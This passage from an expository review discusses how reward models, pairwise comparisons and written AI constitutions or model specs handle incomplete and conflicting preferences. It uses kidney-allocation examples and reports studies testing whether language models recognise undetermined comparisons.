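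Chaining such preferences settles a comparison between two systems only if one dominates the other. In Whitfill and Slocum's main example, one system corrects a dangerous medical error in its answer to one prompt, and another slightly improves its answers to two other prompts. The second system wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each small improvement 0.2, the first system is far better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always find the best available system. They assume that the developer's preferences over systems are complete and that only the data is incomplete.

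Bradley-Terry estimates how much better one answer is than another from how often people choose it. This doesn't solve the problem, because nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice, and an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one. Both improvements therefore get similar gaps in score. Freedman and colleagues' patient scores have the same limitation.

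Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking annotators how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected over 25,000 such judgments from five annotators, who reported that each judgment took roughly 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. They trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone. On comparisons that neither model had seen, the first model's average squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% smaller. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information that the choices don't. However, the annotators didn't pay anything, and a question about price is even more demanding than a forced choice, because someone who can't say which of two answers is better can hardly put a dollar value on the difference.

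Their method also adds up the value of the answers across prompts, so an improvement to one answer is worth the same whatever the system does on other prompts. People can care about patterns that break this assumption. Suppose an exchange will give out two kidneys, each to either a young or an old patient, and the respondent wants 60% of kidneys to go to young patients. Flanigan and Si measure how far a rule is from such a target by adding up the squared errors in each group's share.

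| Young patients get | Old patients get | Distance from her target |
|---|---|---|
| both kidneys | none | 0.32 |
| one kidney | one kidney | 0.02 |
| none | both kidneys | 0.72 |

She would like each group to get one kidney. But in a survey, she has to choose who gets the first kidney without knowing where the second will go. If the second goes to an old patient, choosing a young patient for the first reduces the distance by 0.70. If the second goes to a young patient, choosing an old patient for the first reduces the distance by 0.30. If she averages over the two possibilities, she picks the young patient, and she gives the same answer about the second kidney. The reward model learns to put young patients first and gives both kidneys to them.

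If her target were 50%, the two reductions would be equal and cancel out, so her answers would not depend on the target. Suppose she gives equal shares 90% of the weight and helping a relative 10%. For each kidney, the survey asks whether it should go to her relative or to a stranger. Her answers reflect only her wish to help her relative, so the learned rule gives her relative both kidneys. If 1 means satisfying both priorities completely, that rule is worth 0.10 to her, while giving one kidney to her relative and one to a stranger would be worth 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no amount of data from such one-case questions can reveal the weight of a priority that cancels out in this way.

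An "I can't decide" option wouldn't fix this, because the respondent has a clear view about the whole rule but the question leaves out information she needs. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words and then using comparisons to estimate the weights. They haven't tested this, and priorities that cancel out completely would still need questions about whole rules.

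### The case for one score

Developers have good reasons to keep using one score. It gives training a single quantity to increase, and the simulations suggest that forced answers make the average decision only slightly worse. A system with several scores produces a set of behaviours that don't dominate each other, and someone still has to choose among them. Conventional software has made choices for people for decades without recognizing incomparable options, as Wang points out, and few users have complained.

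Some systems also have no time to ask a person. A self-driving car that handed control to the passenger whenever safety conflicted with comfort would be more dangerous than one with a fixed trade-off. Wang, who is mostly critical of single scores, thinks recognizing hard choices matters more when decisions are infrequent and slow. This also gives developers less reason to worry about worst-case losses in systems whose individual decisions have low stakes.

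For slower decisions, Wang suggests training several reward models with different but acceptable weights. If all the models rank the same option first, the system chooses it. Otherwise, it treats the choice as hard and could ask a person or choose at random. For example, one model might give more weight to age and another to drinking. Both would rank YFH⁺ above YFH, but they could differ on whether either young patient should come before ORH. Wang hasn't tested the idea, and the result would depend on which weights the developer considered acceptable. With a wide enough range of weights, the models' rankings would differ for every pair in which neither option dominates.

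People can also settle a trade-off in advance. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers. Sending livers farther gives patients in different regions more equal access but increases transport times. The researchers identified the dominated policies and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers choose a policy, an algorithm can immediately rank the patients for each liver using a single score.

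## Giving language models stated values

Developers can also write a document stating what they value and train a language model to follow it. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its a model specification. An annotator, often another language model, then judges which of two answers fits the principles better. Like the kidney respondent's statements, a list of principles settles some of these comparisons and leaves others open.

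### When principles settle a comparison

One answer is clearly better than another if at least one principle favours it and none favours the other. This is dominance, with principles in place of attributes. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls it consensus. The paper uses "conflict" for cases where principles favour different answers, and "indifference" for cases where no principle favours either. In one of its examples, two principles conflict because "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful answer but "See a doctor" is better at referring people to experts.

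Consensus among principles can fail to be transitive if comparisons leave out small differences, as the coffee drinker's did. Answer A can beat B, and B can beat C, when each winner is only slightly worse on one principle. But the two losses can add up to a difference large enough to count, so that this principle favors C over A while the others favor A.

A model given the three kidney statements as its principles would find consensus on 19 of the 28 pairs and conflict on the other nine. To measure how often principles conflict over real answers, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and two public datasets in which people had chosen between pairs of answers. GPT-4o judged each pair on one principle at a time, with the option of reporting no clear difference. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, there was either a consensus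 or no clear difference on any principle.

That is far less conflict than the earlier counts suggest, since with 21 independent two-valued attributes, dominance would settle only about 0.5% of randomly chosen pairs. Two answers to the same prompt, however, probably differ in only a few of the ways the principles cover, and principles about avoiding harm tend to favour the same answer.

Rewriting the list of principles may only replace one kind of gap with another. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs that none of them covers, but probably creates more conflicts. Making the principles more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs uncovered.

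### Who decides when principles conflict

When principles conflict, the annotator decides which one matters more. In the first dataset, annotators sided most often with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and least often with helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech. No principle was preferred in every conflict, so the pooled choices were not lexicographic, although some individuals' choices may have been.

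Buyl and colleagues used these conflicts to rank the principles for each annotator, human or machine. GPT-4o's ranking reversed the human order of 35% of the pairs of principles on one dataset and 25% on the other. Reward models fine-tuned on the human choices reversed 14% to 21%. A developer who replaces human annotators with a model may therefore change the priorities among the principles even if their wording stays the same.

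People also went against a consensus, in 29% of such cases in one dataset and 14% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but that may be unfair, because nobody had asked the annotators to follow these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but this is weak evidence of good judgment, because it had also supplied the judgments that defined the consensus.

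Some training methods settle conflicts between principles by chance. Anthropic, in a description of its training quoted by Buyl and colleagues, says the model used one principle from the constitution for each comparison, not the whole list. Suppose a model did this with the three kidney statements, drawing one at random each time. It compares the young light drinker who has had cancer (YRC) with the old heavy drinker who is otherwise healthy (OFH). The statements about age and drinking favour YRC and the one about health favours OFH, so the model would choose YRC two thirds of the time. A reward model trained on those choices would score YRC higher. If the list contained the health statement twice, in different words, the two patients would tie, although nobody's values had changed.

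### Testing a published specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for conflicts and gaps in OpenAI's specification. They drew random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

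Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Asking a model directly for numerical scores often gives unreliable results, so Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible answers to each request, from strongly favouring a value to strongly opposing it. It then matched each real answer to the range. In a varied set of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 led to substantial disagreement across most of the models.

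Zhang and colleagues then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the specification. An answer passed if at least two of three language models rated it compliant.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

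If five very different answers all fail, the principles may conflict so badly that no answer could satisfy them all. For example, the specification tells models to assume users have good intentions and to avoid harm. When a request could serve either research or misuse, refusing violates the first principle and helping may violate the second. But five models from one company could also share a fault, so unanimous failure doesn't prove that the principles conflict.

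The requests in the bottom row (17.9%) show a different kind of gap, because the OpenAI models gave very different answers to them and all passed. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The specification gave the judges no basis for preferring the more useful refusals. A compliance test, like the goals in early planning programs, separates successes from failures but doesn't rank the successes.

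The judges often disagreed about what the specification required, and any two gave the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues wrote their requests to cause conflicts, so these problems should be rarer in ordinary use.

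### Priorities written as CP-nets

If the priorities are in a formal language, a program can find the gaps without interpreting prose. In 2018, Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and Kristen Brent Venable proposed writing a person's preferences as one CP-net and a set of ethical priorities as another. A program measures the distance between the two nets. If they are close enough, the person gets her favourite outcome. Otherwise, the program goes down her ordering until it reaches an outcome close enough to the ethical net's top outcome.

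The distance depends mainly on how many pairs of outcomes the two nets rank in opposite orders. A pair that only one net ranks adds a smaller penalty. A person who hasn't ranked a pair that the ethical priorities rank therefore counts as partly disagreeing with them, even though she might agree if asked.

This approach also needs a fixed list of attributes, which is possible for a kidney exchange but not for a general assistant. A language model can apply written values to requests that nobody foresaw, but the model itself then has to detect when those values don't determine an answer.

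### Whether models notice an open comparison

Hosseini and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar questions, in which a set of stated preferences determined the answer to only one question in each pair. They gave 30 questions of each type to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OSS-120B. On an undetermined question, a model was right only if it reported that the preferences didn't determine the answer.

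The gap was widest for questions about bundles of items. When one bundle was better item by item, the models chose it every time in 11 of 12 combinations of model and preference type, and 85% of the time in the other. When neither bundle was better item by item, no model's answers reflected this in more than 20% of cases. The answers instead relied on the lexicographic assumption described earlier, usually without stating it. Even with credit for answers that did state it, no model scored above 23%.

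Changing the wording did not fix the problem. Hosseini and colleagues rewrote the lists as a description of someone choosing between dishes, and GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B still recognized at most 2% of the undetermined bundle questions. Both did much better, at 33% to 53%, when a question concerned an item missing from the list. A model can notice a missing item just by checking the list. In the bundle questions, as in the nine open kidney pairs, every item is present, and the model has to work out that the stated preferences don't determine an answer.

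Questions about chains caused a different problem. The models received 150 comparisons among 100 items and had to determine whether one item was preferred to another. When the comparisons determined the answer, a chain of length nine connected the two items. Hosseini and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice version with the option "not enough information".

| Model | Chain exists, open question | No chain, open question | Chain exists, multiple choice | No chain, multiple choice |
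|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| OSS-120B | 23% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% | 10% | 100% |

When the models could answer "not enough information", all of them recognized every pair that the stated preferences left unordered, but only Gemini also kept finding the orderings that follow from chains of preferences. OSS-120B and GPT-5.2 did only slightly better than a program that always answered "not enough information".

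All four models found chains of length three among the same number of comparisons. With only 50 comparisons to search, they also found every chain of length nine. The difficulty therefore seems to come from following a long chain among many comparisons that aren't part of it.

Models sometimes acknowledged that no chain of stated preferences connected two items, but gave a definite answer about the pair anyway. This was true of 40% of Gemini's definite answers about such pairs and 13% of Claude's. Claude more often relied on counting each item's wins and losses.

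### Warnings, examples and code

A developer might warn the model that some questions have no answer. When Hosseini and colleagues did this for bundles, GPT-5.2's score on undetermined questions rose from 0% to 80%, but its score on determined ones fell from 100% to 43%. Gemini's scores changed similarly. The warning made both models generally more cautious but not much better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

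Worked examples helped some models more, but only with the kind of gap the examples showed. On questions about an item missing from the list, Claude, Gemini and OSS-120B scored between 83% and 97% when given examples of missing items. When given examples of undetermined bundles instead, all three scored 0%. GPT-5.2 did poorly with both kinds of examples. A developer relying on examples would therefore have to predict which kinds of gap will come up.

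Letting the models write code removed the errors that came from long lists, but only on determined questions. The models got every undetermined question about bundles and rankings wrong because they built their assumptions into the programs. For example, code that compares the best item in each bundle returns a winner even when the person's preferences don't determine one.

Developers could avoid this by giving the model a tested program that looks for a chain in each direction and reports when it finds neither. The model would still have to translate the person's words into statements correctly, but the program would work out what follows from them.

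All four models date from 2025, and newer ones have appeared since. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6-Astra mostly erred the other way, by holding back. But their ranking tasks hid only one comparison, so the results don't show how well the model would search for a long chain among 100 items.

### How models choose between kidney patients

A model usually picks someone when asked who should get a kidney, even if it has been given no stated values. Dickerson and colleagues gave each model the 28 pairs of patient profiles 30 times. Every model agreed with people on which two profiles ranked highest and which two ranked lowest. The rankings differed on the middle four, where the three statements leave most comparisons undecided.

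Several models gave one attribute strict priority. Whenever two patients differed in age, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 chose the younger one, regardless of drinking and health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B chose the lighter drinker whenever the patients differed in drinking, regardless of age and health. People also tended to put age first, but they favoured an old patient with no other disadvantage (ORH) over a young one with two (YFC).

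These priorities could depend on how the researchers asked. In the main experiment, each model could see its earlier answers. When Dickerson and colleagues removed those answers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro no longer favoured either attribute when choosing between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health, and instead chose whichever patient the question called Patient A. With these two models, the order of the descriptions would decide who gets the kidney in the open pair YFH and ORH.

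Dickerson and colleagues also gave the models comparisons from McElfresh and colleagues' study with the option to flip a coin. People in that study flipped the coin 30% of the time, but the models seldom did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped it more often than the other models, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with options such as "I need more information" made little difference overall.

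Training on human decisions partly helped. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four small and medium-sized open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on 10 more decisions per person. When a coin flip was an option, accuracy rose from 41–46% to 56–66%. After training, all four models flipped the coin, which none had done before.

But the models often flipped the coin in different cases than people did. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the training examples described the patients but not the person deciding, and people flip coins for different reasons. A small neural network trained only on these decisions predicted 67% of them correctly, about the same as the best language model.

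### When models do abstain

Models abstain much more often when the question is about values in general. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. The models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and these neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of each model's answers. "Depends" is often the right answer, because whether truthfulness should outweigh privacy can depend on whose secret it is and who is asking.

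Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values by how often each won in the abstract comparisons, ignoring neutral answers. They then compared this ranking with the model's choices in concrete dilemmas where it had to pick a side. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.7 when the model could stay neutral in the abstract comparisons, and about 0.2 when it couldn't. Forcing it to answer had apparently obscured the priorities that guided its choices in the dilemmas.

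Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This brought a few models' choices closer to their stated values but moved many others' further away, including those of all the Claude models. One possible reason is that the instructions included priorities the models had never stated. Each ranking ordered all 16 values, although every model had given neutral answers to nearly half or more of the comparisons.

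### One ordering or several

A model's choices may not come from a single ordering. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models every pair from each of four lists of 50 items. Depending on the list, the models had to choose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person whom a runaway car should hit. Each pair appeared many times, in both orders and with four wordings.

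Suppose a model's choices came from a single set of scores plus independent random noise. If it usually chose x over y and y over z, it would choose x over z at least as often as it made either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. The academic who meets her student at the nearest place also breaks this rule, although her ranking on any given day is transitive.

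Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which each choice comes from one of up to five orderings, picked at random with fixed probabilities. The table gives the effective number of orderings, which is 1 when one ordering accounts for every choice and rises as the probabilities become more even.

| Chooser | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 |
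| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| People | 2.6 | not tested |

Across all four tasks, one ordering was roughly enough in 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Several orderings usually predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as one did, and the gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

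Several orderings can reflect confusion as well as separate sets of values. Separate values seem plausible for people, whose most common ordering protected children and pregnant women, while another protected doctors and executives. Cities have only one correct order by population, so several orderings there must reflect confusion. DeepSeek-R1, for example, ranked Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. The extra orderings in moral dilemmas could be partly confusion too, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that related errors across comparisons could look like several orderings.

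If the orderings do represent different values, averaging them into one score would hide the disagreement, much as a reward model hides which comparisons a respondent left open. A developer could instead treat the orderings as a multi-utility representation, keeping the comparisons on which they all agree and leaving the rest open.
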